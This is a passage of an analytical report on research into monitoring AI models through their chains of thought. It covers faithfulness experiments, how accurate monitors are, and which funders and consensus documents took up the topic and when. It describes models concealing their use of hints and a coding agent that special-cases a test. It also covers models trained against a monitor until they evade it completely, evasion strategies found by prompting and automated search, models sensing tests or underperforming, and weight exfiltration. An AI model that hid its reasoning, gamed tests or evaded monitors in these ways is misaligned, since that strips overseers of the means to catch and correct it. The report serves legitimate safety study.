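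Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that a chain of thought can leave out a hint and still be faithful in what it includes. They tested three small models, and by the usual hint test at least 80% of the chains were unfaithful. When they replaced each of those chains with three dots, the answer changed for more than 20% of them in many settings, and for 60% with one model and type of hint. The chains whose removal changed the answer had contributed to it without mentioning the hint.

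They also sampled many chains for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k samples would mention the hint. With the professor hint and k = 16, the estimate reached almost 90% for one model. Extra samples made little difference when the hint was in metadata or in the formatting of examples. Resampling therefore helps distinguish omissions that vary between samples from more persistent ones, but the result is less reassuring for monitoring. If only one chain in ten mentions a hint, 16 independent samples have about an 81% chance of including a mention (1 − 0.9^16), but a monitor that reads the single chain behind a real action would see no mention nine times in ten.

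### METR's reply with harder clues

On 8 August 2025, METR published the most direct reply to the faithfulness experiments. One of its authors was Tamera Lanham, who three years earlier had proposed overseeing models through their written reasoning. METR made the hints harder than in the earlier experiments because it thought easy ones revealed little about dangerous behaviour.

It replaced the multiple-choice questions with math problems that had whole-number answers, which made lucky guesses unlikely, and kept only problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts. It then added one of 131 clues to each problem. Some clues stated the answer directly. A harder one, in a note about a code change, gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. If the model then solved the problem, it had almost certainly used the clue.

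METR examined 21,272 runs in which the clue was too complex for the model to use without a chain of thought, and found only three in which the model plausibly hid both the clue and the steps it took to work it out. This standard was looser than Anthropic's, which required the model to acknowledge the clue. A model that claimed to have seen the numbers in a dream would pass METR's standard if it then wrote out the calculation. Models did not reliably meet Anthropic's standard, even when the clues were hard.

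For monitoring, the more useful test was whether another model, OpenAI's o3, could detect that something was wrong when given the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that did not. It caught about 99% even when the clue was so easy that the monitored model did not need to write about it. An unfaithful chain of thought could therefore still show a monitor that something was wrong.

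These numbers would be less impressive in ordinary use, where misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 runs involve misbehaviour. A monitor with the same accuracy would catch about 99 of them but also raise about 3,800 false alarms, so only one alarm in 39 would be real. A developer could tolerate that only if each alarm took little effort to handle.

METR's set-up probably made detection easier too. METR had to use odd prompts to get the models to rely on the clues, and the honest runs came from different prompts and easier problems. Expert prompt writers spent 119 hours trying to make models hide what they were doing, and could not produce runs that the detector missed. But METR says that prompting alone cannot show that a model is unable to hide its reasoning.

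Google DeepMind's Emmons and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion a month earlier, using only the company's Gemini models. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated that experiment on eleven models from six families. All eleven followed simple hints more often than chance would explain, often without disclosing it. When the hint required a calculation, most models' concealed use of it fell close to the chance level. For GPT-5.5, the excess over chance fell from 38 percentage points to about 5.

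The models may have avoided the harder hints because they could not work them out, or because they were less willing to use them once they had to reason openly. Dhoot and colleagues could not tell which. They also gave the models no reason to hide anything. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) argues that monitoring is not guaranteed to work even when a model needs its chain of thought to complete a task.

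Even METR expects monitoring to miss some behaviour that takes little thought, such as flattering a user, taking a job applicant's race or sex into account, or behaving slightly differently during a test. The last would worry anyone who relies on tests to decide whether a model is safe. METR suggests making such behaviour harder to carry out without written reasoning. For instance, a model may be able to lie without first writing out its reasoning, but two copies questioned separately would have to coordinate on the same lie.

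### When a monitor fails on honest reasoning

In November 2026 Li and colleagues added that a monitor can fail even if the reasoning is not at fault, which is a different reason for caution. They asked a version of DeepSeek's model to look for security flaws in code, then removed a pattern in its activations associated with spotting a flaw. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random patterns. This is modest evidence that the reasoning reflected something that affected the answer.

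A jury of three language models then graded the analyses as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jurors had the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, but they chose the right grade only 42% of the time. Grading every analysis as correct would have been right 53% of the time. Across the three models tested, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one case it unanimously accepted a coherent account of a memory error that could not happen.

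The second study had the opposite result. The researchers told the model that an expert favoured a wrong answer, and a monitor correctly identified whether the model had changed its answer in all 22 test cases. But a rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the chain of thought had added nothing. Seven attempts to find a small part of the network that controlled the effect also failed. The monitor's success therefore could not show that the reasoning was faithful.

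Li and colleagues come closer than the other critics to criticizing priorities. They warn of "misdirected research investment", in which people blame unfaithful reasoning for a monitor's mistakes and spend money making models write longer or more explicit chains, when the monitor was the weak point. A funder could avoid this by asking applicants which problem they intend to solve. But the warning is about what the money funds, and would apply equally to a funder that had waited until 2027.

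The security test was also harder than much of what a safety monitor has to do. The jurors had to judge whether a technical argument was right, with no plain statement of bad intent to look for. It takes much less expertise to notice that a coding agent has written "Let's hack". The researchers expect newer models such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 to make better monitors, but say that people would still have to test each one on the behaviour they want to detect.

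### Limits that the position paper admits

Korbak and colleagues had already stated much of the sceptics' case. They first warn against a false sense of safety. If a model can do its harmful reasoning in its activations, a harmless-looking chain of thought is weak evidence that the model is safe. For example, if the coding agent adds its special case for 29 February and writes only that it is "fixing the date logic", the developer could not conclude that the agent had meant to write a general fix.

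Some dangerous actions may need little reasoning, and Korbak and colleagues expect fewer tasks to require written reasoning as models become able to do more of it in their activations. There are already signs of this. Dhoot and colleagues found that most of their models needed a chain of thought to multiply large numbers, but it improved Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy by at most 12 percentage points. They conclude that developers must establish monitorability separately for each model. A consensus document that endorsed the method in general could be out of date by the next model release.

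More advanced models may also detect monitoring. They could then stop writing out their reasoning on easy tasks and deliberately obscure it on hard ones. The models that Dhoot and colleagues tested usually wrote out their reasoning even when they did not need to. This is encouraging for now, but training against a monitor could remove that tendency.

The last limitation is the most relevant to people who set research priorities. Korbak and colleagues warn that a firm promise never to train on the chain of thought could rule out even process supervision that would make models much safer. If a funder or an international body had turned the July 2025 paper into a fixed rule, it might have blocked a better safety method to preserve chain-of-thought monitoring, which is imperfect.

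Opinion on supervising models' reasoning had already changed once. Commenting on the online announcement of the position paper by Korbak and colleagues, one reader recalled that the safety community had preferred process supervision a couple of years earlier, because it rewards a model for reasoning in ways that people endorse. DeepMind in 2022 and OpenAI in 2023 had published papers making that case. A consensus document written in 2023 might therefore have advised developers to supervise reasoning steps, a practice that many of the same people considered dangerous by 2025.

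For a sceptic, this is probably the best example of what a slow process can filter out. Its strength depends on how much agreement there had been, and Rohin Shah, a senior author of the position paper, disputed the commenter's memory of that. He said that perhaps five or ten of Google DeepMind's thousands of employees had been keen on process-based training for safety reasons. The commenter also thought the paper's advice made sense for the time being and did not ask anyone to wait. They warned against "anchoring too hard" on a property that depended on current training methods, and suggested that developers build ways to revise their commitments.

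### Whether a temporary method deserves long-term money

If readable reasoning may disappear, a funder might do better to support interpretability. Future models will still have activations, whatever their architecture or training, so a tool that reads activations could outlast the chain of thought. A researcher commenting on *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* called chain-of-thought monitoring a great method where it is available, but thought it reasonably likely to fail on the models that most need control, because those models might reason in a form people cannot read. The researcher's team therefore worked mainly on other safeguards.

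Interpretability cannot yet replace chain-of-thought monitoring, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledged in January 2026. Korbak and colleagues present monitoring as a medium-term measure that may not work on superintelligent systems. They hope that a few more years of readable reasoning would let researchers study capable models, practise other safety techniques under easier conditions, and get useful work out of models they do not fully trust. Some of that work could go towards interpretability.

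The risk that readable reasoning will disappear matters more for long projects than for short ones. Suppose, for illustration, that readable reasoning has a 70% chance of surviving each year. A six-month project would then have about an 84% chance of finishing while its results were still useful, and a three-year project only about 34%. A funder who believed those numbers would have good reason both to put its three-year grants into interpretability and to fund short monitoring projects immediately, since waiting a year for consensus would cut the six-month project's chance from 84% to about 59%.

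## How long the delay was

Given those odds, a year's delay would matter a great deal, but whether there was one depends on how it is measured. OpenAI offered money for research on chain-of-thought faithfulness in December 2023, 273 days before it released o1, so by that measure there was no delay. The Singapore drafters did not list monitorable chains of thought among their particularly important research priorities until July 2026, nearly two years after the release.

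Both figures are correct. Whether the response was prompt or late depends on the date from which the delay is measured, and on whether naming the topic, ranking it or funding it counts as the response.

### What a funder could have known

The earliest defensible start date for the delay is 3 August 2022, when Tamera Lanham proposed overseeing models through their written reasoning. A funder who read the proposal could have seen that it was worth testing, but nobody had yet shown that a monitor could catch anything this way.

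By the end of 2023, a funder could also draw on experiments by Turpin and colleagues and on tests for encoded reasoning by Lanham and colleagues. Open Philanthropy was still recommending those tests to applicants in 2025 as "a good place to start".

OpenAI's grant programme suggests what a funder could do with this knowledge. OpenAI took applications until 18 February 2024 and promised to reply within four weeks. A graduate student with one of its one-year, $150,000 fellowships could therefore have spent almost six months on faithfulness before o1 came out. But the student would have been studying prompted reasoning, so this looks more like early interest in a related topic than early work on monitorability.

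The case for research on chain-of-thought monitorability became much more concrete on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI published its announcement and system card. These justified naming the topic, but the company's one small test of monitoring was weak evidence for ranking it above other topics.

o1 is a better starting point than DeepSeek's R1 for judging how quickly Open Philanthropy noticed, because Open Philanthropy almost certainly began drawing up its 21 research areas before R1 came out on 20 January 2025. One could argue for measuring the delay in outside research from R1, since anyone could read its chains of thought. Open Philanthropy's call came 17 days after R1, and Schmidt Sciences' came 52 days after.

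The third candidate is 10 March 2025, when OpenAI announced the experiments by Baker and co-authors. A funder now had evidence that reading a model's reasoning helps a monitor, and that training against the monitor can undo that benefit. The method was also clearly going to matter beyond OpenAI. In its call that month, Schmidt Sciences listed reasoning models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic.

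It therefore seems fairest to measure the delay in naming the topic from the release of o1, and the delay in ranking it among research priorities from the March experiments. Measuring from 2022 is fair only for funders whose job is to back ideas long before they are practical, though some philanthropic funders would describe their job that way.

### The dates

The table gives intervals in days, with a minus sign where the event came before the starting date. Where only the month of a document's publication is known, the table gives a range based on the first and last days of that month. "Funding" means that someone offered money for the topic, which can happen long before a researcher receives any.

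Schmidt Sciences' timeline for applicants gives 13 March as the launch date of its call, but the call itself is dated 8 April. The April date cannot be the launch date, because Gajarawala (2025), in *Schmidt Sciences Technical AI Safety RFP on Inference-Time Compute*, had already announced the call on 18 March. Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, welcomed participants to the second Singapore meeting on 18 May.

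| Event | Uptake of the topic | From Lanham's proposal (3 Aug 2022) | From o1 (12 Sep 2024) | From the March experiments (10 Mar 2025) | From the position paper (15 Jul 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI opens its grant programme, 14 Dec 2023 | Naming and funding (faithfulness only) | 498 | −273 | −452 | −579 |
| First International AI Safety Report, Jan 2025 | None (covers chains of thought, but not monitoring them) | 882 to 912 | 111 to 141 | −68 to −38 | −195 to −165 |
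| Open Philanthropy opens its call, 6 Feb 2025 | Naming, ranking and funding | 918 | 147 | −32 | −159 |
| Schmidt Sciences opens its call, 13 Mar 2025 | Naming and funding | 953 | 182 | 3 | −124 |
| First Singapore meeting, 26 Apr 2025 | Naming | 997 | 226 | 47 | −80 |
| First Singapore Consensus, 8 May 2025 | Naming | 1,009 | 238 | 59 | −68 |
| Korbak and colleagues publish the position paper, 15 Jul 2025 | Not a consensus document or funding call | 1,077 | 306 | 127 | 0 |
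| First Key Update to the International AI Safety Report, Oct 2025 | Naming | 1,155 to 1,185 | 384 to 414 | 205 to 235 | 78 to 108 |
| Second Key Update, Nov 2025 | Naming | 1,186 to 1,215 | 415 to 444 | 236 to 265 | 109 to 138 |
| Second International AI Safety Report, Feb 2026 | Naming at most | 1,278 to 1,305 | 507 to 534 | 328 to 355 | 201 to 228 |
| Second Singapore meeting, 18 May 2026 | Ranking (in the text published in July) | 1,384 | 613 | 434 | 307 |
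| Second Singapore Consensus, Jul 2026 | Naming and ranking | 1,428 to 1,458 | 657 to 687 | 478 to 508 | 351 to 381 |

The International AI Safety Report can count only as naming a research topic, because it does not rank or fund them. Writing on the first edition ended 84 days after o1, the shortest time in the table, while Open Philanthropy had 147 days.

Everyone who named the topic in the first half of 2025 did so within eight months of o1's release. They differed much more in how long they took to rank it. Open Philanthropy named and ranked encoded reasoning at the same time, whereas the Singapore drafters ranked the topic 419 to 449 days after publishing their first edition.

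The delay was partly due to bad timing. The first Singapore meeting took place 47 days after OpenAI announced the March experiments. That gave the drafters time to cite the study, but perhaps not to reach broad agreement about how much it mattered. They then had no regular opportunity to raise the topic's rank until the next edition. Evidence that appears a few weeks later can therefore delay a topic's ranking in a consensus document by more than a year.

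The intervals after the position paper support the same conclusion. Bengio and colleagues cited the paper in a Key Update within about three and a half months, while the Singapore drafters did not meet again for 307 days.

### One call from launch to results

Even a quick call for proposals takes a long time to produce research. Schmidt Sciences opened its call 182 days after o1 and gave applicants 48 days to send a short expression of interest. It planned to invite full proposals in May 2025 from the applicants it liked best. It wanted teams that could start in the third quarter of that year, 62 to 153 days after the first deadline. Projects were to last 12 to 18 months.

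Adding up the stages gives the time from o1 to the end of a project:

- Earliest: 182 + 48 + 62 + 365 = 657 days, for a 12-month project starting on 1 July 2025.
- Latest: 182 + 48 + 153 + 547 = 930 days, for an 18-month project starting on 30 September 2025.

On this timetable, the projects would finish between July 2026 and March 2027, roughly two to two and a half years after o1. The research accounts for more than half of that time. Even if Schmidt Sciences had opened the call on the day OpenAI released o1, the first project would not have ended until around the end of 2025.

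It is harder to tell how closely the projects kept to this timetable, because Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* features 20 projects on inference-time compute without giving their award dates. Judging by their titles, at least five concern the faithfulness, legibility or monitoring of chains of thought, including one on whether chain-of-thought monitoring will significantly improve safety.

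Universities' announcements help only a little in measuring the delay. Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026) reported on 2 April that Aylin Caliskan had won $300,000 to study motivated reasoning in language models. That was 385 days after the call opened, but the lab described it as a 2025 award, so Schmidt Sciences may have made its decision months earlier. Stanford's *Vasilis Syrgkanis receives Schmidt Sciences Science of Trustworthy AI award* describes a project closer to monitoring, in which Syrgkanis and Andrew Ilyas of Carnegie Mellon University plan to make chains of thought better reflect how models reach their answers. Stanford gives no date for the award.

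Researchers also publish before their grants end, so a project's end date is a late estimate of when its first results appear. One possible early result is *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, which shares most of its title with one of the funded projects and came out in November 2025, about eight months after the call opened. If the grant began in the third quarter, the team had at most five months to complete the paper, so they had probably started beforehand. The paper is about training models to follow higher-priority instructions, which concerns control of the model's behaviour rather than oversight of its reasoning.

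Schmidt Sciences' *Scientific Outputs*, a selection of work by the organisation's grantees, includes two papers from the same safety programme in May and June 2026. One is about computer worms that use AI agents, and the other is about a statistical method for estimating how models improve with scale. Because the list is only a selection, it is weak evidence that the projects on chains of thought had produced little by then.

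The delay also affects what a funder knows when it chooses its next topics. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) sets out the organisation's priorities for 2026. Even a 12-month project that began at the start of the third quarter of 2025 would have run until the middle of 2026, so Schmidt Sciences probably had to choose those priorities without final results from the previous call.

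Open Philanthropy's timetable was no faster. A typical project would take 6 to 24 months, so someone who applied on the closing date, 15 April 2025, and took all the recommended time would finish between February 2026 and August 2027, about 17 to 35 months after o1.

A more recent grant may not produce its main results until 2028. In April 2026, the University of Maryland announced that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had awarded $270,000 for Sarah Wiegreffe's work (*Sarah Wiegreffe Receives Grant to Stress-Test the Future of AI Transparency*, 2026). Wiegreffe plans to measure how many tokens of reasoning a model needs as problems get harder. Her team will then limit how many of those tokens a supervisor can see, to find where monitoring starts to fail. She also plans to study encoded reasoning, and to disable some of a model's internal pathways so that it has to reason in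 writing.

This is close to what Open Philanthropy had asked for 14 months earlier, although the university does not connect the grant with that call. If the project lasts 6 to 24 months from the announcement, it will finish between October 2026 and April 2028. Wiegreffe thinks it is plausible that dangerous tasks will continue to require visible reasoning, but says there is still no strong evidence for this.

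Research inside companies can avoid most of these stages. Baker and co-authors had results 179 days after o1's release, before any team funded by Schmidt Sciences was due to start. A Google DeepMind team published *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* in October 2025, about three months after the position paper. The comparison somewhat overstates the companies' speed, because their researchers were already working on the subject and had access to the models. But it suggests that a funder who wants an answer within months should look for a team that has already started.

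### Which delay was longest

For a topic that reached researchers through a funding call, the research itself was the longest stage. Schmidt Sciences took 182 days after o1 to notice reasoning models and open its call. Projects were due to start 110 to 201 days later and then run for 365 to 547 days. That is longer than the first two stages combined, on either the shortest or the longest estimates. Critics can fairly complain about the first two stages, but most of the third is the time needed to do experiments.

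The consensus documents had a different bottleneck. The Singapore Consensus named chain-of-thought faithfulness 238 days after o1 but did not rank it until about 14 months later. That second gap was the longest delay that an institution could have shortened substantially by changing its own schedule, for instance by publishing revised priorities between editions.

A funder that waited for the consensus before opening a call would have faced a far longer delay. If it had opened the call on the day the second Singapore Consensus came out and then followed Schmidt Sciences' timetable, its projects would finish between October 2027 and August 2028, more than three years after o1. Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences saved most of that time by acting before the Singapore Consensus had ranked the topic.

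Changing the starting date affects only the time it took to notice the topic, because each later stage is measured between events whose dates stay the same. Counted from the March experiments, that time falls to three days for Schmidt Sciences and 59 days for the first Singapore Consensus. Open Philanthropy had acted before the experiments. The later delays then make up an even larger share of the total.

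The finding reverses if the delay is counted from Lanham's proposal in August 2022. Schmidt Sciences opened its call 953 days later, far longer than its grantees would need for their research. Noticing is the longest stage only if the count starts before mid-March 2024 for a 12-month project, or before mid-September 2023 for an 18-month one. Both dates come before the first reasoning model. The claim that noticing was the slowest stage therefore depends on believing that funders should have acted while models still reasoned only when prompted. Even then, counting OpenAI's 2023 programme as uptake shortens the delay to 498 days, which is within the range Schmidt Sciences allowed for a single project.

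## Whether consensus documents and grants steered the work

How much these delays mattered depends on whether researchers were waiting for someone to set priorities. Baker and co-authors were not, since OpenAI employed them, supplied the models, and announced their results three days before Schmidt Sciences opened its call. If most of the important research began this way, the consensus documents mainly recorded it, and publishing them earlier would have changed little. But if the calls drew in people who would otherwise have studied something else, each month of delay postponed some of the work.

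### Who wrote the main papers

The table covers fourteen works from March 2025 to November 2026 on how far people can trust or monitor a chain of thought. Among them, *CoT Red-Handed* (Arnav and colleagues, 2025) stress-tests monitors, *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) sets out a research plan, and a 2026 paper by Kaufmann and colleagues covers when developers can safely train on a chain of thought. Where an organisation's own staff wrote a work, their employer is assumed to have paid for it.

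| Work | Published | Where the authors worked | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and co-authors | Mar 2025 | OpenAI | Employer |
| Arcuschin and colleagues | Mar 2025 | Mixed, including Google DeepMind | Not established |
| Chen and colleagues | Spring 2025 | Anthropic | Employer |
| Arnav and colleagues | May 2025 | Mixed, including Google DeepMind | Not established |
| Emmons and colleagues | Jul 2025 | Google DeepMind | Employer |
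| Korbak and colleagues | Jul 2025 | Mixed, including all three companies | Employers |
| Barez and colleagues | Jul 2025 | Led from Oxford | Not established |
| METR | Aug 2025 | METR | Employer |
| *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* | Oct 2025 | Google DeepMind | Employer |
| Schulz | Oct 2025 | Meridian, a research organisation in Cambridge | Open Philanthropy's call, at least for related work |
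| OpenAI, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* | 2025 | OpenAI | Employer |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | 2026 | Mixed, including Google DeepMind | Not established |
| *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* | Oct 2026 | Researchers on German and EU grants | Public research grants |
| Li and colleagues | Nov 2026 | Universities in Australia and the United States | Not established |

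Nine of the fourteen had at least one author at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and one company's team wrote five of those. Only Schulz's plan has a known link to any of the three funding calls. The German-led exception had support from three sources other than safety funders: Germany's research ministry, its national research foundation and the EU's Horizon programme.

The companies had authors on six of the seven works published before August 2025 and on three of the seven published since. This would fit with companies having begun work on the subject and others having followed, but fourteen works are too few to establish a trend.

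The sample probably overstates the companies' role, because it consists of well-known works and the position paper's title page makes company staff unusually easy to identify. The title page also gives affiliations as of July 2025, so some authors may have worked elsewhere when they did the research. The table omits newer papers, including *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026), *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026), *OwlSight* (2026) and *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026). Regardless of who funded them, all five cite either the position paper or earlier research by OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

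The dates are better evidence than the counts. Baker, Arcuschin, Chen, Arnav and their co-authors had published their four papers by the end of May 2025. Schmidt Sciences did not expect its projects to start until July. A team that applied to Open Philanthropy on the first day and took all the recommended time would have had a decision in June. It is almost certain, then, that neither call influenced those papers. The first Singapore Consensus cites two of them, so it was recording work that companies had already done.

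Researchers who explain what prompted their work point to the position paper. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, from Google DeepMind, cites the position paper's request for standard evaluations and offers a measure of how monitorable a model is by default, when it isn't trying to hide anything. Schulz cites its appeal for more research. The position paper was neither a consensus document nor a funding call, and it benefited from having been signed by many of the people best placed to act on it.

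### Awards for research on chains of thought

Open Philanthropy's call led to grants on the topic it had starred. Good Ventures, which makes grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, has published two of them. *Meridian — Avoiding Encoded Reasoning in LLMs* records $244,614 for Julian Schulz and Anandmayi Bhongade to spend a year testing ways to keep chains of thought faithful. *University of Maryland — Study on Encoded Reasoning in LLMs* records $218,000 for Ashwinee Panda and Tom Goldstein to spend a year studying encoded reasoning in models that solve mathematics problems.

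These total $462,614, a little over 1% of the $40 million that Open Philanthropy expected to spend. An even split among the 21 research areas would have given encoded reasoning about four times as much, so a star on the list evidently did not guarantee a large budget. However, Open Philanthropy may have funded related work under other headings, such as control evaluations, and its successor later gave University of Maryland researcher Sarah Wiegreffe $270,000.

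Schmidt Sciences lists its funded projects without amounts. About a quarter of those on inference-time compute have titles that put them squarely on this subject:

- A Dual-Framework for Grounding AI Reasoning: Measuring Faithfulness via Code Execution and Debugging
- Faithfulness and Safety of Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning
- Improving the Legibility of Inference-Time Reasoning for Scalable Oversight
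- Quantifying, Attributing, and Improving Faithfulness in Chains of Thought
- Will Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Significantly Improve Safety?

These five would have cost $2.5 million at the call's maximum of $500,000 each. Tech Policy Lab reported a neighbouring award of $300,000 for Aylin Caliskan's study of motivated reasoning. Stanford gave no amount for the project by Syrgkanis and Ilyas, which may be one of the five.

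The Alignment Project spread its money more widely. It had £27 million for 60 projects, an average of £450,000 each, with grants ranging from £50,000 to £1 million according to UK AISI. Of the three projects UK AISI describes, the closest to chain-of-thought monitorability is Scientist AI, from Yoshua Bengio's non-profit LawZero. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The other two projects are about the economics of incentives and the mathematics of training.

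A fourth award went to Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping. ELLIS Institute (2026) reported that the award would support five researchers for two years to study whether models can tell when they are being tested. This research is relevant to chain-of-thought monitoring because a monitor can catch a model's written remarks about being tested, but counting the grant as funding for monitorability would overstate the connection.

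### What one grantee has produced

Schulz's roadmap of October 2025 is the clearest output so far from someone funded under these calls. Good Ventures does not date the grant, so the money may have paid for the roadmap or come afterwards to fund carrying it out.

Schulz proposes how a developer could use chain-of-thought monitoring in a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. For example, to argue that a model is unlikely to copy its own weights to an outside computer, the developer would first show that the model cannot do this without a chain of thought, and then show that a monitor would catch it reasoning about the attempt.

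The first part is hard to test accurately. If a model that isn't allowed to write a chain of thought reasons in its reply instead, the test will overstate what it can do without written reasoning. The test can also understate this ability, because some models do better when they can produce filler text, and a model might deliberately perform badly.

For the second part, Schulz builds on the experiments by Emmons and colleagues, who gave models more and more help in evading a monitor. They explained the monitoring to the models, suggested ways to hide their reasoning and gave them an unmonitored space for planning. They also used an automated search to find evasion strategies, which worked better than the ones people had written. Finally, they trained models against the monitor, and with enough training the models evaded it completely.

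Schulz argues that a developer monitoring a widely used model should assume it has all the help a prompt can provide, since it may come across papers that explain how to hide reasoning. The training result is harder to interpret, because a developer would have to know whether ordinary training had put as much pressure on the model as the experiment did, and nobody yet has a rigorous way to compare the two. The roadmap adds project proposals and prediction markets on technical milestones, such as whether the leading systems will still be reasoning models. Most of the experiments it calls for had not yet been done.

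### Why the companies had a head start

To compare ordinary training with training against a monitor, a researcher needs to know what happened during a model's training, and for the leading models only the companies that built them know this. These companies can examine intermediate versions, repeat part of a run with a different reward and read the full chains of thought at every stage. Baker and co-authors could study the effects of penalising bad thoughts because they could train a model at OpenAI.

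Li and colleagues distinguish four levels of access to a model's reasoning, from deepest to shallowest: the activity inside the network, the unedited chain of thought, a summary or filtered version of it, and the explanation shown to users. A summary may leave out the hesitation and backtracking from which a monitor could judge how confident the model was, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. The final explanation may differ even more from the original, because it is meant to be clear or persuasive.

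The coding agent that special-cased 29 February might write in its unedited reasoning that a general fix is hard and that returning the expected value will satisfy the test. A summary could reduce this to "resolved a leap-year edge case", which is accurate but useless to the monitor. If an outside researcher then reported that the agent's reasoning was unmonitorable, the company could reply that its own monitor, reading the original, would have caught the problem.

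Outsiders therefore often use models whose weights anyone can download. Li and colleagues ran all their own experiments on three such models, the largest with about 70 billion parameters. They left to future work the gap between unedited reasoning and what companies disclose. The same difficulty affects small grants. Manifund, a platform for funding individual projects, hosts a grant to test faithfulness on ten open-weight models. An AI-written rating on the project's page, from October 2026, includes a warning that summarised reasoning would limit any extension to the leading models.

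A large grant can pay for computing power, but not for a record of how OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra. Compute is becoming less of an obstacle, however. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) used Tinker, a commercial training service, for every experiment, and so did not need a laboratory's own infrastructure. Anyone who wants to repeat the experiments exactly will have to use the same service.

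### Questions that outsiders could still answer

Outsiders can test whether a finding holds beyond the company that reported it, as Dhoot and colleagues did when they repeated Google DeepMind's experiment on models from six families. A company has less reason to spend time on its competitors' models, and a result is more trustworthy when someone without a stake in the product has reproduced it.

They can also study how much reasoning a task requires. Schulz says researchers can immediately begin testing dangerous capabilities without a chain of thought, and Wiegreffe's grant funds similar work. Open-weight models also suit the Maryland study of encoded reasoning, since researchers can read every word and change it. With access to training, they can vary a reward and see how the text changes, at least at a modest scale.

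Universities may even have an advantage in judging monitors, because this work depends more on finding people who know a subject well than on having the newest model. Li and colleagues gave an independent security expert exactly what their jury of language models had seen. The expert agreed moderately with the original human labels, while the jury agreed only slightly with the expert or the labels. The task was therefore difficult but possible, and the monitor did it poorly.

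Outsiders cannot determine whether a company's next model will be less monitorable than its last, or which change in training caused any decline.

### The same people on both sides

The researchers and the writers of priorities overlapped. Five of the position paper's 41 authors also contributed to the first Singapore Consensus: Bengio, Dan Hendrycks, Buck Shlegeris, Julian Michael and Martín Soto. Bengio was one of the eight planners who wrote the consultation draft. Song and colleagues also list Fazl Barez, one of the sceptics, and Michael Belinsky of Schmidt Sciences among the contributors.

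Five people are a small share of the more than 100 who attended, but there were other links. Three of the five writing coordinators, Max Tegmark, Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, had already written papers with people who would sign the position paper. Tegmark and Casper, for instance, had co-written a review of open problems in interpretability with Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom. These connections may help explain how work only weeks old got into the Consensus.

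The overlap is even closer at the Alignment Project. *Research Areas in AI Control (The Alignment Project by UK AISI)* (Stastny, Korbak and colleagues, 2025) set out the project's research areas on AI control on 1 August, seventeen days after the position paper. Three of its five writers (Korbak, Shlegeris and Alan Cooney) had signed the position paper. UK AISI also lists the work of Korbak and colleagues among its own research on control, and names Bengio and Shlegeris among the expert advisers who guide the programme's focus. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the project's £27 million, about a fifth, and Anthropic is another backer.

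When a funding list and a research paper recommend similar things within weeks of each other, it is hard to tell from the timing whether one influenced the other or the same few people wrote down their view twice. The second explanation seems more likely for the Alignment Project's control agenda. If so, publishing the agenda earlier would have done little for the people who wrote it, since they already held these views, and any benefit would have gone to people outside the group.

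### Whether the calls brought in new people

The funders say they want to reach outsiders. Schmidt Sciences writes that leading laboratories do most safety research on the largest models and that academics are underused, partly because companies have weaker commercial reasons to pay for basic safety science. Open Philanthropy invited people who had "barely thought about" its topics and described its call as partly an experiment to gauge demand for funding.

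There is some evidence that calls for proposals influence research. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker, in comments collected under the name maxnadeau in *That seems like a very nonstandard use of the term “Constellation”*, credits a colleague with writing parts of the call that attracted better proposals. The grantmaker says the colleague supported dozens of projects, and that many of the researchers would otherwise have stayed out of AI safety. This is direct testimony that a call changed what people did, but it comes from someone encouraging readers to become grantmakers, and it concerns interpretability and theory, the colleague's specialities.

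The Alignment Project received 800-odd applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Far fewer institutions have an established alignment group, so many applicants were probably new to the field. UK AISI funded economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and information shape behaviour. They seem unlikely to have applied this work to alignment without some encouragement, though they may already have been looking for somewhere to apply it.

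Korbak and colleagues gave two examples when they warned about architectures that reason without writing anything down. One was a model from February 2025, described in a paper with Jonas Geiping as first author and Tom Goldstein as last. Goldstein later received money through Open Philanthropy's call to study hidden reasoning in text, and Geiping received money from the Alignment Project to study models that recognise tests. Their architectural work could make monitoring harder, and the grants may have drawn them towards oversight. The grants may equally have paid for an interest they already had.

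The calls could also have increased the amount of work without changing its direction. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Open Philanthropy funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Open Philanthropy, describes Open Philanthropy as the largest philanthropic funder in the area. The $40 million planned for the 2025 call was more than three times the 2024 amount. An increase that large would matter to a university group with no company to pay its salaries, even if the group had chosen its topic on its own.

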